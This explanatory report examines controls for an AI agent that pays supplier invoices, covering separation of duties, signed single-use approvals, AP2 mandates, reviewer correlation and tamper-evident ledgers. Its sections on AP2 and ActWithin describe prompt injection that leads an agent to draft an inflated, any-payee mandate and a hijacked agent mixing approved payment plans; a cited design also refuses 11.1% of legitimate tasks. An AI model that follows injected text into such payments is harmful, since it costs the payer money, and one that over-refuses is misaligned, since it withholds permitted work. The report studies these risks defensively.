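The company can deal with this without separating every step. It can withhold payment rights from the agent that reads invoices, as in the design with the form, and have a fixed program make the payments. The agent needs separation at run time because outsiders can steer it. Weber's argument still holds reasonably well for the fixed program, except when credentials are stolen.

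### What the standards require

NIST, the American standards agency, covers separation of duties in control AC-5 of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that federal agencies and many companies use. An organisation must identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation", which it chooses itself, and set up access permissions that support this separation. NIST says violations can span several systems, so an organisation should consider all of its systems together. It also advises that the people who administer access shouldn't administer the audit functions.

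AC-5 refers to individuals, whereas the next control, on least privilege, explicitly includes processes that act on behalf of users. Another control, on dual authorisation, requires approval from two authorised individuals, so a second service identity wouldn't count. AC-5 still seems to apply to a program that does all four duties, though a company could argue that it doesn't because a program isn't an individual. The program's permissions are part of the access that AC-5 requires the organisation to arrange, and individuals control the program.

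The three controls that NIST added to the catalogue in August 2025 cover other subjects. NIST is also planning versions for AI systems, with proposed uses for both single agents and groups of agents. These versions may settle how separation of duties applies to software.

GAO's standards, known as the Green Book, also refer to individuals, so they apply to a service identity mainly through the people who control the program that uses it.

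The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. It doesn't list which duties to separate, so companies and their auditors have to work out which combinations of duties could lead to false accounts. Acciarri and Sullivan of PwC suggest that companies ask whether this assessment includes the software that coordinates their agents. Some companies have probably left it out, since PwC's advisers think their clients need to ask.

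### Costs, and substitutes for small companies

Separate identities require extra credentials and more work to keep the ledger consistent, and they add more programs that can stop a payment. If each program works 99% of the time, a chain of four independent programs works $0.99^4$, or about 96%, of the time. With one run a day, the company would have a failed run about every 25 days instead of every 100.

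The checks can also block legitimate work. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design that divides planning, approval, execution and auditing among separate roles. The design stopped most attacks but also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Sandhu warned in 1990 that users will try to get around security they see as an unnecessary hindrance, a risk to consider before adding a fourth identity.

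Dividing a payment between identities doesn't prevent collusion. NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, and Clark and Wilson suggested choosing them at random, so that a dishonest employee can't know who the partner will be. This helps when one person has to persuade another, but it does little for five copies of the same agent, because a prompt injection that works on one copy may work on any of the others.

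A company with two employees can't give four duties to four people. It can still use dynamic separation, which lets Anna and Ben each create and release payments, as long as every payment needs both of them. Outsiders can also take on some of the duties. The invoice program could create and post the payments, the owner could release them in the bank's app, and an outside bookkeeper could get the statement directly from the bank and reconcile it once a month. It would then take all three parties for a wrong payment to go through and pass the reconciliation. The owner would spend perhaps a few minutes a day releasing payments.

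If the owner doesn't want to release every payment, the company can let the program pay alone and limit the possible loss. Suppose the program has a daily limit of €2,000 that it can't change, and the owner compares the bank statement with the company's orders every Friday. The company can then lose at most €10,000 in a working week before the owner checks. If the owner checks only once a month, the company could lose more than €40,000.

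## Approving a payment: what is approved and by whom

If the owner has to release every payment in the bank's app, the invoice program can no longer pay alone. This helps only if the bank makes the payment the owner saw. Suppose the invoice agent shows the manager the message "May I pay Acme?" and he clicks yes. If the company's software records only the click, it has no amount or account number to compare with the payment. The agent can then send Acme €62,000 instead of €6,200, send €6,200 to somebody else, or pay the same invoice twice, and each payment will appear approved.

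### One approval from start to finish

The remedy is an approval that covers exactly one payment and works only once. For Acme's invoice, the payment program first writes the details in a fixed form:

```
pay to:        account 55104417
amount:        6200.00 EUR
reference:     Acme invoice 2291
approval no.:  80315
valid until:   Friday 18:10
```

It then works like this:

1. The manager's approval app shows him these lines and computes their hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the text. Changing a single digit produces a different hash, and there is no practical way to find another text with the same one.
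2. He approves, and the app signs the hash with a private key that only he can use. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't produce one.
3. The agent sends the signed approval to the payment system. This is either the bank or a small program that alone holds the credential for releasing payments.
4. The payment system computes the hash again, from the payment it is about to make, and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature, the deadline, and whether anyone has already used approval 80315.
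5. If every check passes, it pays and marks the approval as used.

| Check | Error it stops |
|---|---|
| The signature is the manager's | The agent, or a thief, writes its own approval |
| The hashes match | The account, amount or reference changes after the manager approves |
| The approval is in date | Someone finds last month's unused approval and uses it |
| The approval is unused | A retry, or a thief, pays the same invoice twice |

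The payment system has to check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in a single step. If the program retries after a lost connection, two copies of the same request may arrive almost at once, and both could pass the check before the system marks the approval. The system can prevent this by marking the approval as used and writing the payment instruction in one database transaction.

The form should contain the account number as well as the supplier's name. If the manager signs only "Acme" and somebody then changes Acme's account number in the supplier list, the hash still matches and the money goes to the new account. Both programs must also format the details the same way, as AP2's *Implementation Considerations* points out for its own hashes. If one writes "6200.00" and the other "6.200,00", the hashes differ and Acme doesn't get paid.

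In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested similar checks at eBay. In their simulation, attackers used a valid approval twice or redirected it to a different merchant. A program that checked only the signature and the deadline stopped none of these attacks, as expected, because neither check could detect them. A program that also checked the context and allowed each approval only once stopped them all. The more useful result is that this took only about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second. The payment system also doesn't need to remember used approvals forever, because the deadline check rejects them once they expire.

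Even if each approval can be used only once, two approvals can together exceed a shared budget. In *Provable Compliance*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a design that reserves the amount against the budget before issuing a single-use credential for the payment. They work for ChainIT, which develops this system.

All of this fails if the payment system accepts some payments without approval, as the bank in the example does below €500. It also fails if the service identity can use the manager's key, because the service identity is then still a minimal sufficient group by itself, even though the log shows the manager's name.

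### AP2's mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to agents that shop for people. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, further standardisation will take place at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards.

AP2 calls its signed approvals mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the agent gives it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment, including the payee, the amount and the card or account to use. Both contain a hash of the merchant-signed checkout, so a thief can't use a stolen payment mandate to pay for a different purchase.

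A closed mandate covers one finished purchase, while an open mandate sets limits within which the agent can choose a purchase later. When the user is present, the process in AP2's *Flow Examples* resembles the manager's approval above. The agent fills a cart, the merchant signs it, and the user sees the final purchase and approves closed mandates for it.

A user who is going to be away might instead tell the agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for at most $1,000. The user then signs open mandates that contain these limits and the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the tickets go on sale, the agent signs the closed mandates itself and presents them along with the open ones. If a merchant or credential provider can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly.

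AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the checks to different roles:

| Role | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Trusted surface, the screen where the user approves | Show the mandate and get the user's informed consent |
| Merchant | Check that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed and any limits in the open mandate |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and the card network if involved | Check the payment mandate and its limits before releasing a payment credential |
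| Merchant's payment processor | Check that the payment credential is for this checkout |

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The other roles in the table may, but ordinary code has to do their checking. One company may play several or all of the roles. If it plays all of them, the purchase still has every mandate that AP2 requires, but whoever controls that company's systems controls all the checks.

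AP2 is less strict about using an open mandate twice. Under AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the agent's software must not sign a second closed mandate under the same open one until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. The credential provider, the network and the payment processor may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. A buyer that relies on single use should therefore ask whether its payment provider rejects them.

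An open mandate can allow repeat payments within a total budget, for example monthly and at most 12 times. AP2's *Payment Mandate* makes the expiry time optional, so a careful company would always set one. The same page defines the limits on an amount in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example, so a developer could easily be unsure whether the limit is $100.50.

The invoice company could use closed mandates for ordinary invoices and an open one for its office rent. If suppliers signed their invoices as AP2's merchants sign checkouts, a thief with access only to Acme's email couldn't replace the account number, because he wouldn't have Acme's signing key. Suppliers would have to adopt signing, and the company would have to know their real public keys, so this won't help with most invoices soon.

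### A valid signature on the wrong mandate

The signature shows that nobody has changed the mandate since the user signed it, but the mandate may still differ from what the user wanted, because an agent drafted it and other people's text may have influenced that agent.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high in at least one of five ways of setting up the protocol. They found no complete public AP2 system to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. Their ratings describe the risk before an operator adds any protections.

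In one demonstration, the user wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant's descriptions and prices lead the agent to draft an open mandate with a limit of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. The user accepts the merchant's explanation that the purchase may need some headroom, and signs the mandate. When the merchant later charges $80, every signature is valid and the price is within the signed limit.

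AP2's designers consider preventing prompt injection infeasible, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the mandate's limits to restrict the damage. Aviv and colleagues show that this protection is weaker when the agent helps set those limits. They recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, warn the user when the mandate would allow any payee, and reject a maximum above the one the user asked for.

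The manager's approval app has the same weakness. If the agent took the account number from a thief's invoice, the manager can sign the hash, and the payment system will confirm that it is paying the account he approved. He can hardly judge an eight-digit number by eye, so the app should look up the account in the supplier list itself and show him something like "Acme's account since 2019" or "not on the supplier list".

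### Batches that may still change

An approval that was correct when the manager signed it can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the manager approves €6,200 for Acme, then approves €5,900 instead after a credit note arrives. Until somebody cancels the first approval, both are valid and the agent can use either. The payment system can avoid paying both by checking the invoice number as well as the approval number, but it may have no way to determine which amount is current.

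*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for batches of business payments. In its example, a company has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units (say, thousands of euros). Before leaving the agent unattended, the payer approves the four original recipients, one alternative recipient for each, and a rule that at most one payment may switch to its alternative. The company later decides to switch only the payment of 12, but the payments are due before the payment system can verify that decision.

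If somebody takes over the agent in that interval, they can combine payments from different approved plans. Each payment has a valid signature and the right amount for its approval, so checking them one at a time finds nothing wrong. The payment system can limit either the total amount or the number of payments it sends to alternative recipients.

| Limit on alternative recipients | Worst case | Amount sent to wrong recipients |
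|---|---|---|
| At most 12 units | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to each of the three unwanted alternatives | 24 |
| At most one payment | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to one unwanted alternative | 16 |

The payer approved switching the largest payment, so the amount limit can't be lower than 12. But that limit would also allow all three small payments, so ActWithin limits the number of payments.

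No other rule can guarantee a loss below 16 without blocking a plan that the payer approved. Suppose the company decides to switch only the first payment, but the agent carries out another approved plan, which switches only the second. The agent then sends 12 to the old recipient and 4 to the wrong alternative, for a total loss of 16. The payment system has to allow this, because the payments would be the same if the company had chosen that plan.

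More generally, suppose the payer allows up to $q$ switches and each alternative payment has the same amount as the original. Let $H$ be the sum of the $q$ largest payments. Let $K$ be the largest total that the other payments can make without exceeding $H$, and $S$ the sum of the $q$ largest among those other payments, or of all of them if there are fewer than $q$. If the agent can submit any mixture of payments before the deadline, the worst cases are

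$$R_{\text{amount}} = H + K, \qquad R_{\text{count}} = H + S.$$

In the example, $q = 1$, $H = 12$, $K = 12$ and $S = 4$, which gives 24 and 16. The two limits are equally good when all payments are the same size or when at least half of them may switch.

Zheng and colleagues calculated worst-case losses for batches built from 356,613 simulated transaction amounts that IBM published. For batches of 16 to 64 payments in which a quarter could switch, the count limit reduced the total worst-case loss by 16.2% to 16.9%. On a set of 1,980 amounts from constructed payment scenarios, the reduction was 10.1% to 12.5%. When they kept that set's original payment sequences and allowed one switch, the reduction was 2.7%.

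A local test of MetaMask's software for delegated cryptocurrency payments also used both limits. With eight payments and up to two switches, there were 37 approved plans, and all went through under either limit. The count limit reduced the worst wrong payment by 13.7%.

The guarantee is precise, but the improvement is modest. A company that manually sets a correct limit on the number of payments gets the same protection. AP2 already has count limits and budgets, and Zheng and colleagues haven't tested ActWithin with it. They also had to invent the alternative recipients, so the percentages don't show what real companies would save.

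The invoice company would usually do better to wait for the manager's decision. Under the same model, the loss falls to zero if the payment system can verify the final plan before it pays, and a supplier can normally wait until Monday. If a few payments can't wait, the company can limit the switches for those and hold the rest. Cancelling an old approval also has to take effect in time. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, where somebody cashed the original of a reissued $544 cheque before the university had stopped payment on it, and the university never recovered the money.

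### Reviewers who miss the same errors

The company still has to choose an approver who notices when the payment is wrong. A second reviewer can catch some of the wrong payments the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 10% of wrong payments and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. The share may be higher in practice, because both reviewers may find the same payments difficult, such as those to suppliers with similar names.

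Let $p$ be the share of wrong payments that each reviewer misses, and $r$ the correlation between their misses. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's result then has an average of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. The correlation is the covariance divided by this variance, and the covariance is the share that both miss minus $p^2$. Rearranging gives

$$\text{share that both miss} = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

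The earlier example had 60 wrong payments a year. With $p = 0.1$, the second reviewer helps this much:

| Correlation $r$ | Both miss | Wrong payments left per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only 45% of the errors that the first one missed, although the company pays for a second review of every payment.

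Errors are probably highly correlated when the same model reads an invoice twice, as with the two Beckers. But a person and a model can also miss the same errors. If the manager sees only the agent's summary, "Becker Labs, €3,400, matched to an open order", he cannot tell that the invoice came from Becker Logistics. Giving him the original invoice would reduce the correlation more than replacing him with a cleverer manager who sees the same summary.

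The company can measure the correlation between its reviewers' misses by adding wrong payments to a test queue that can't send money. Suppose it plants 200, and each reviewer misses 20, including 11 that both miss. Then $p$ is 0.1, the share that both miss is 0.055, and $r$ is 0.5. This result only covers mistakes like the planted ones. A thief looks for an invoice that gets past both reviewers, so an average correlation isn't a reliable way to estimate the thief's chances.

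### How carefully people approve

Good measurements of human approval come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of the prompts. By August 2026, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* was 97%.

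A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 5 of the company's 1,000 monthly payments are wrong, a manager who rejects only those 5 has a 99.5% approval rate, the same as a manager who rejects 5 correct payments and approves all the wrong ones.

Testing people with commands they should reject is more informative. Hyrax reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall during the session.

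Anthropic reported these results when explaining why it had made the classifier's mode the default, and they concern commands rather than payments. A manager who is personally responsible for the company's money may well be more careful than a software tester. But 1,000 invoices a month is about 50 every working day, so he would reach the fiftieth prompt daily. South likewise warns that, as agents spread, users may face thousands of authorisation requests and approve them by reflex.

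Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. It infers that developers read plans carefully and click through the prompts. That seems plausible, though people may also reject a plan because they want a different feature, which is little evidence of their ability to spot danger. The finding suggests asking the manager fewer, more substantial questions. It doesn't justify putting 50 payments in a list with one "approve all" button, which he could click just as automatically.

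### A person, a model or a fixed rule

A fixed rule is an ordinary program that approves a payment when it meets written conditions, such as a known account, an open order and an amount no larger than the order allows. The program can sign approvals with its own key, on a server that the invoice agent can't control.

| Approver | What it can see | Cost | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
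| Person | Anything he takes the time to look up, including by phoning the supplier | Perhaps a minute for a routine payment | Errors late in a long queue, or ones that his screen leaves out |
| Second model | The invoice, emails and records that the company gives it | Probably a few cents, plus upkeep | Errors that the first model also makes, and injected instructions if it reads the invoice |
| Fixed rule | The fields in the form and the company's own lists | Programming, and correct payments that it stops | A wrong payment that meets every condition |

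The rule is the best approver for any condition the company can state exactly. It checks the 900th account number the same way as the first, and text in an invoice can't make it grant an exception. But if the order is still open and the amount fits, it will approve an invoice for goods that never arrived, which a person could catch by asking the warehouse.

A second model is useful between these two because it could notice that an invoice charges for 40 hours of work when the supplier's email mentioned 14, which would be hard to write as a rule. The classifier in Anthropic's test stopped a promising 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, but it still let 116 through. If the company uses a model only to stop payments that the rule has approved, the model's mistakes can delay a payment but can't release one that the rule would have refused.

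The approvers work best together if each gets the cases it is suited to. In an invented example, the model can stop any of the 1,000 monthly invoices, the rule then approves 960, and the other 40 go to the manager. Reviewing all 1,000 for a minute each would take him nearly 17 hours a month. Reviewing only the 40 for five minutes each takes under three and a half hours and gives him time to phone a supplier whose account has changed. The company should also send him a few of the payments that the rule approved, because otherwise nobody will notice if the rule is wrong.

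The approver's screen shouldn't show the model's verdict until he has entered his own. If he sees "no problems found" beside every payment, he is more likely to miss the same problems the model missed.

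## Keeping records the payer cannot alter

Even good approvers let some wrong payments through, and the company then depends on its records to find them. A record helps most if nobody can change it unnoticed, it contains every payment, and someone other than the payer wrote it. A record can easily have one of these properties without the other two.

| Record | A change would show | Contains every payment | Someone else wrote it |
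|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed log that the pipeline writes, without Tuesday's payments because of a crash | Yes | No | No |
| Spreadsheet in which the pipeline lists every payment and which anyone can edit | No | Yes | No |
| Bank statement for one of the company's two accounts, saved in a shared folder | No | No | Yes |

A company that buys an "immutable" ledger should therefore still ask how it would notice a missing entry, and who writes the entries.

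### A hash chain with three entries

A hash can reveal whether a payment was changed between approval and release. A hash chain can reveal changes anywhere in a ledger, because each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous entry's hash.

Working out a real hash takes a computer, but a toy version needs only arithmetic. Each entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the amount and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

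| Entry | Payee | Amount | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acme | €6,200 | 0 | 218 |
| 2 | Becker Logistics | €3,400 | 218 | 938 |
| 3 | Landlord | €2,500 | 938 | 93 |

For entry 2, 7 × 218 + 3,400 is 4,926, and dividing that by 997 leaves 938.

If somebody later changes entry 2 to €3,900, its hash should be 441, but the ledger still has 938. If they correct that hash too, entry 3's hash is wrong, because it was computed from 938. They then have to change entry 3's hash from 93 to 602 and recompute the hash of every later entry.

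The toy hash is easy to defeat because it gives the same value for €4,397 and €3,400. A real hash doesn't have this weakness in practice, and it also covers the rest of the entry, including the payee and the date.

### False entries and rewritten chains

If the pipeline pays Becker Labs by mistake and posts the payment, the chain preserves the entry without revealing the mistake. If the pipeline pays and never posts, the chain has no gap, because the next entry links to the last one that exists. Whoever holds the ledger can also change an entry and recompute all the hashes after it, which takes a computer well under a second for a year of the company's payments, about 12,000 entries.

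The company can guard against a rewritten chain by storing the latest hash with someone else. Suppose the pipeline sends it to the controller after every run, and she keeps it where the pipeline can't write. On Friday she has 93, the hash of entry 3. If somebody changes entry 2 over the weekend and recomputes the rest, entry 3 has the hash 602 on Monday. She can tell from the mismatch that Friday's entries have been altered, though not which one was changed.

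Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, wanted to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might take over later. Their conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, takes the hash chain from earlier work and adds a secret key that changes with every entry. Leaving out the encryption, the steps for entry $j$ with contents $D_j$ are

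$$Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, D_j), \qquad Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j).$$

$Y_j$ is the chain, as in the toy example. $Z_j$ is an authentication code, which nobody can compute without the key $A_j$. Once the program has written the entry, it replaces the key with the key's hash and destroys the old key. A thief who takes over the server at 02:14 gets the current key but can't compute the earlier keys from it, so he can't forge codes for earlier entries. A trusted machine that kept the first key can compute all the others and check every code.

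The thief can still cut entries off the end, so the program writes a closing entry when it finishes. If he removes the last ten entries, he can't write a new closing entry after the ones that remain, because the key for that position is gone.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the machine can make it log anything. They also note that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one, which takes something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. Bangladesh Bank had a printer, but it printed nothing on the night of the theft. In an email that *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) answers, Kelsey repeats that the method only works if the machine is still trustworthy when it writes the log. This seriously limits the method's use for an invoice agent, whose mistakes are usually already in the entry when the pipeline writes it.

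In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* dropped the assumption that the log's keeper starts out trustworthy. The keeper has to publish a signed hash after each new entry, and the scheme works only if outside auditors check that later hashes are consistent with earlier ones. The auditors also have to compare the hashes they were each given. Otherwise the keeper could show the controller a ledger that ends in 93 and the tax inspector one that ends in 602, and each would look fine on its own.

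Checking a plain chain means going through every entry in between. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event is in the log could take 800 MB of data with a chain, compared with 3 KB with their design. Their design is a tree that combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole log. Trillian, a current program for such logs, uses the same kind of tree, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. The invoice company adds only 12,000 entries a year, so a plain chain is enough.

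How often the company lodges the hash matters more at this size. With about 50 payments a day, lodging it weekly leaves up to 250 entries that somebody could rewrite without contradicting a lodged hash, and lodging it nightly leaves up to 50. Schneier and Kelsey say the owner can set the frequency according to how often he expects a break-in. They also suggest that machines write their latest hashes into each other's logs, so that a thief would have to alter several logs at once.

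### Entries that go missing

A ledger can lose entries even when nobody tampers with it. Jing measured this on the file where the design with separate roles records its decisions and actions. The file was complete when the test cases ran one after another, but it lost some entries when several programs wrote to it at once.

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
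| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

The test also left 12 torn lines, fragments that a program can't read as entries. A lock fixed this by making each program wait its turn, write its entry in one go and make sure the entry is on the disk before the next program starts. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long, which hardly matters at 50 payments a day.

Jing ran the test on a single Windows computer and wrote to the file under deliberate load, so the invoice pipeline would probably lose far fewer entries. A proper accounting database should also handle simultaneous writes. But engineers often keep an agent's log in a plain file like this one, and writes would collide at month-end, when the company runs several copies of the agent. The program that read Jing's file skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so the paper recommends a separate check that counts them.

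A hash chain might not have helped. If two programs both read 938 as the latest hash and the file keeps only one of their entries, the remaining chain is still valid. Numbering helps more if the payment system numbers each payment before anyone posts it. A ledger that goes from payment 5207 to 5209 is then visibly missing 5208. A missing last number doesn't leave a gap, so the controller also needs the latest number from the payment system. Numbering doesn't catch a thief who uses a stolen credential to instruct the bank directly, because that payment never gets a number.

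### Posting under a separate identity

Engineers can keep the crash protection of a single database transaction and still separate the rights to pay and to post. The payment system, the small program that checks approvals and alone can release money, writes a message about the payment instead of the ledger entry itself:

1. In one transaction, the payment system stores the payment instruction and an event: "payment 5208, €6,200 to account 55104417, Acme invoice 2291". Either both exist or neither does.
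2. It sends the instruction to the bank.
3. A posting program, with its own identity on another server, reads the event and posts it to the ledger. It can read events and post entries, but it has no payment rights.
4. In the same transaction as the ledger entry, the posting program stores the number 5208, so that it can recognise the event if it sees it again.

The payment system no longer needs permission for the ledger. It also fills in the event from the instruction it is about to send, so the invoice agent can't describe the payment differently to the ledger.

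A crash at any point leaves something that the programs can recover from.

| When the crash happens | What is left | What happens after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 is complete | Nothing | The payment system starts again |
| Before the bank gets the instruction | Instruction and event | The payment system sends the instruction |
| After the bank gets it, before the reply arrives | An instruction that looks unsent | The payment system sends it again, and the bank has to recognise 5208 |
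| After the ledger entry, before the event is marked as done | An event that looks new | The posting program finds 5208 in the ledger and skips it |

The design can't avoid retries, because a missing reply can mean that either the request or only the reply was lost. The design therefore has to make repeated requests harmless. If the bank doesn't detect repeated payment numbers, the payment system should check the status of payment 5208 with the bank before sending anything again.

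Matching payee and amount is a poor test for duplicates. Acme may well send two genuine invoices for €6,200 in the same week, and a program that compares only those fields would leave one out of the ledger. Comparing payment numbers avoids this, but it won't catch an invoice that the company pays twice under two payment numbers, so the payment system also has to check the supplier's invoice number.

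The ledger now lags behind the payments, usually by seconds. But if the posting program fails on Friday evening, Monday's ledger will lack the weekend's payments until the program catches up. Somebody should get a warning when an event has waited more than, say, an hour to be posted.

When a payment bounces, the posting program should add a correcting entry and leave the original alone. Bookkeepers have long worked this way, and the practice suits a hash chain, which any edit would break. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, a later refund, recall or dispute likewise gets its own record, which refers to the sealed original.

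Whoever controls the payment system can still write a false event when making a payment, and the posting program will copy it, but that person can't change the entry later.

### Records that the pipeline doesn't write

To find entries that were false from the start, the controller has to compare the ledger with records the pipeline had no part in producing, such as the bank's statement, the purchasing department's orders and the suppliers' statements. Each reveals different errors. Unless otherwise noted, every payment in this table except the thief's is also in the ledger.

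| Error | Bank statement | Purchase order | Supplier statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline paid Acme but never posted it | Yes | No | Yes, Acme lists as paid what the ledger lists as open |
| It paid Becker Labs instead of Becker Logistics | No | Only if the order number on the invoice belongs to Logistics and somebody checks it | Yes, Logistics still lists the invoice as open |
| It paid the same invoice twice | No | Only if the total exceeds the order | Yes, the supplier lists a credit |
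| A thief used a stolen credential to pay himself | Yes | No | No |
| It paid a supplier that a thief had invented | No | Yes, nobody ordered anything | No |

The company needs all three because only the bank statement reveals the thief's direct payment, only the missing order reveals the invented supplier, and only the supplier statement reliably catches the two honest mistakes.

None of them would reveal an invoice for goods that never arrived if the order was genuine and the supplier did not question the payment. To catch this, the controller needs the warehouse's record of deliveries.

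These records are independent only if the pipeline can't write to them, so the agent can't have the "order edit" permission. The statements also have to reach the controller directly, which didn't happen in Dixon.

Reconciliation takes time, so a small company might do the three comparisons at different intervals. The bank statement is easy to compare every day, because both sides are lists of payments that a program can match. The order check can run before the payment. A person has to explain the differences in supplier statements, but checking the ten largest suppliers once a month is much better than not checking any.

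### What an entry needs for attribution

To trace a wrong payment, the controller needs more than the name "svc-invoices". A useful entry might look like this:

```
payment no.:    5208
step:           4, release the payment
identity:       svc-release
agent version:  invoice-agent 3.2, model and instructions of 1 October
user:           a.meyer
approval:       80315
rules:          version 17, all conditions met
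inputs:         hash of invoice PDF; order 4471 as of 17:52
time:           18:04:11
```

This is close to the compliance guidance that Jing summarises, which lists the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it used, the operation, the result of the policy check and the time. Under that guidance, the system should record all this when the event happens rather than piece it together at the end. Blackburn and colleagues include the version of the rules, so that a later reviewer can see which rules produced a decision.

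Each field narrows the search. If version 3.2 has a bug, the controller can list every other payment that version 3.2 handled. If the invoice contained a hidden instruction, she can look for other payments with the same input. If the approval is missing, somebody bypassed the payment system.

The fields are only as reliable as the program that writes them. The payment system should write the approval number, because it has just checked the signature. The user's name should come from a token that the login service signed. The program that fetches the invoice, rather than the agent, should compute its hash. The company also has to keep the PDF, since nobody can recover an invoice from its hash. Storing the PDF outside the chain lets the company delete an old invoice that contains personal details without breaking the ledger.

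Keeping only the invoice and rerunning the agent when there is a question isn't dependable if the agent uses a language model. Jing gave three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the same decisions five times each, at the setting that should make their answers vary least. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. The developer of a hosted model may also change it without notice. The entry should therefore contain the values the agent extracted at the time, and an "agent version" that covers only the company's own software is not enough.

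### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

In NIST's catalogue of controls, AU-9 covers the protection of audit information. NIST doesn't list it among the controls that its August 2025 release changed. In a separate publication, SP 800-53B, NIST assigns the controls to low, moderate and high baselines, depending on how much harm a failure of the system could do. The first row below is the basic control. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists the other five as additions to it:

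| Requirement | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion | Low, moderate, high |
| Let only a chosen group of privileged users manage the logging | Moderate, high |
| Store the logs on a physically different system | High |
| Protect their integrity with cryptography | High |
| Use hardware that can write only once | None |
| Require two people to move or delete logs | None |

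According to STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, logs should be stored separately so that an attacker who takes over the system doesn't get them too. Hash chains fall under the cryptographic requirement. A company that follows the moderate baseline isn't required to have separate storage or hash chains.

The word "unauthorised" also leaves a gap. If an engineer has given the service identity permission to delete its own log, the deletion is authorised, and the basic control arguably doesn't prohibit it. At the moderate baseline, the company has to choose who manages the logging, and it should exclude the service identity. AU-9 also protects only existing records and doesn't ensure that they are complete or true.

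STIGViewer reproduces NIST's explanation that audit information includes everything needed to audit what a system did. That clearly covers the agent's log and probably the ledger, at least when the ledger is the only record of what the pipeline paid.

Jing cites Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring people and assessing their creditworthiness but not paying suppliers, so the duty probably doesn't apply to the invoice pipeline. A fixed script without a language model is also unlikely to count as an AI system. The duty could apply if the company gave the agent other work, such as ranking job applicants who apply through the same mailbox. The company's ordinary bookkeeping and tax rules apply either way.
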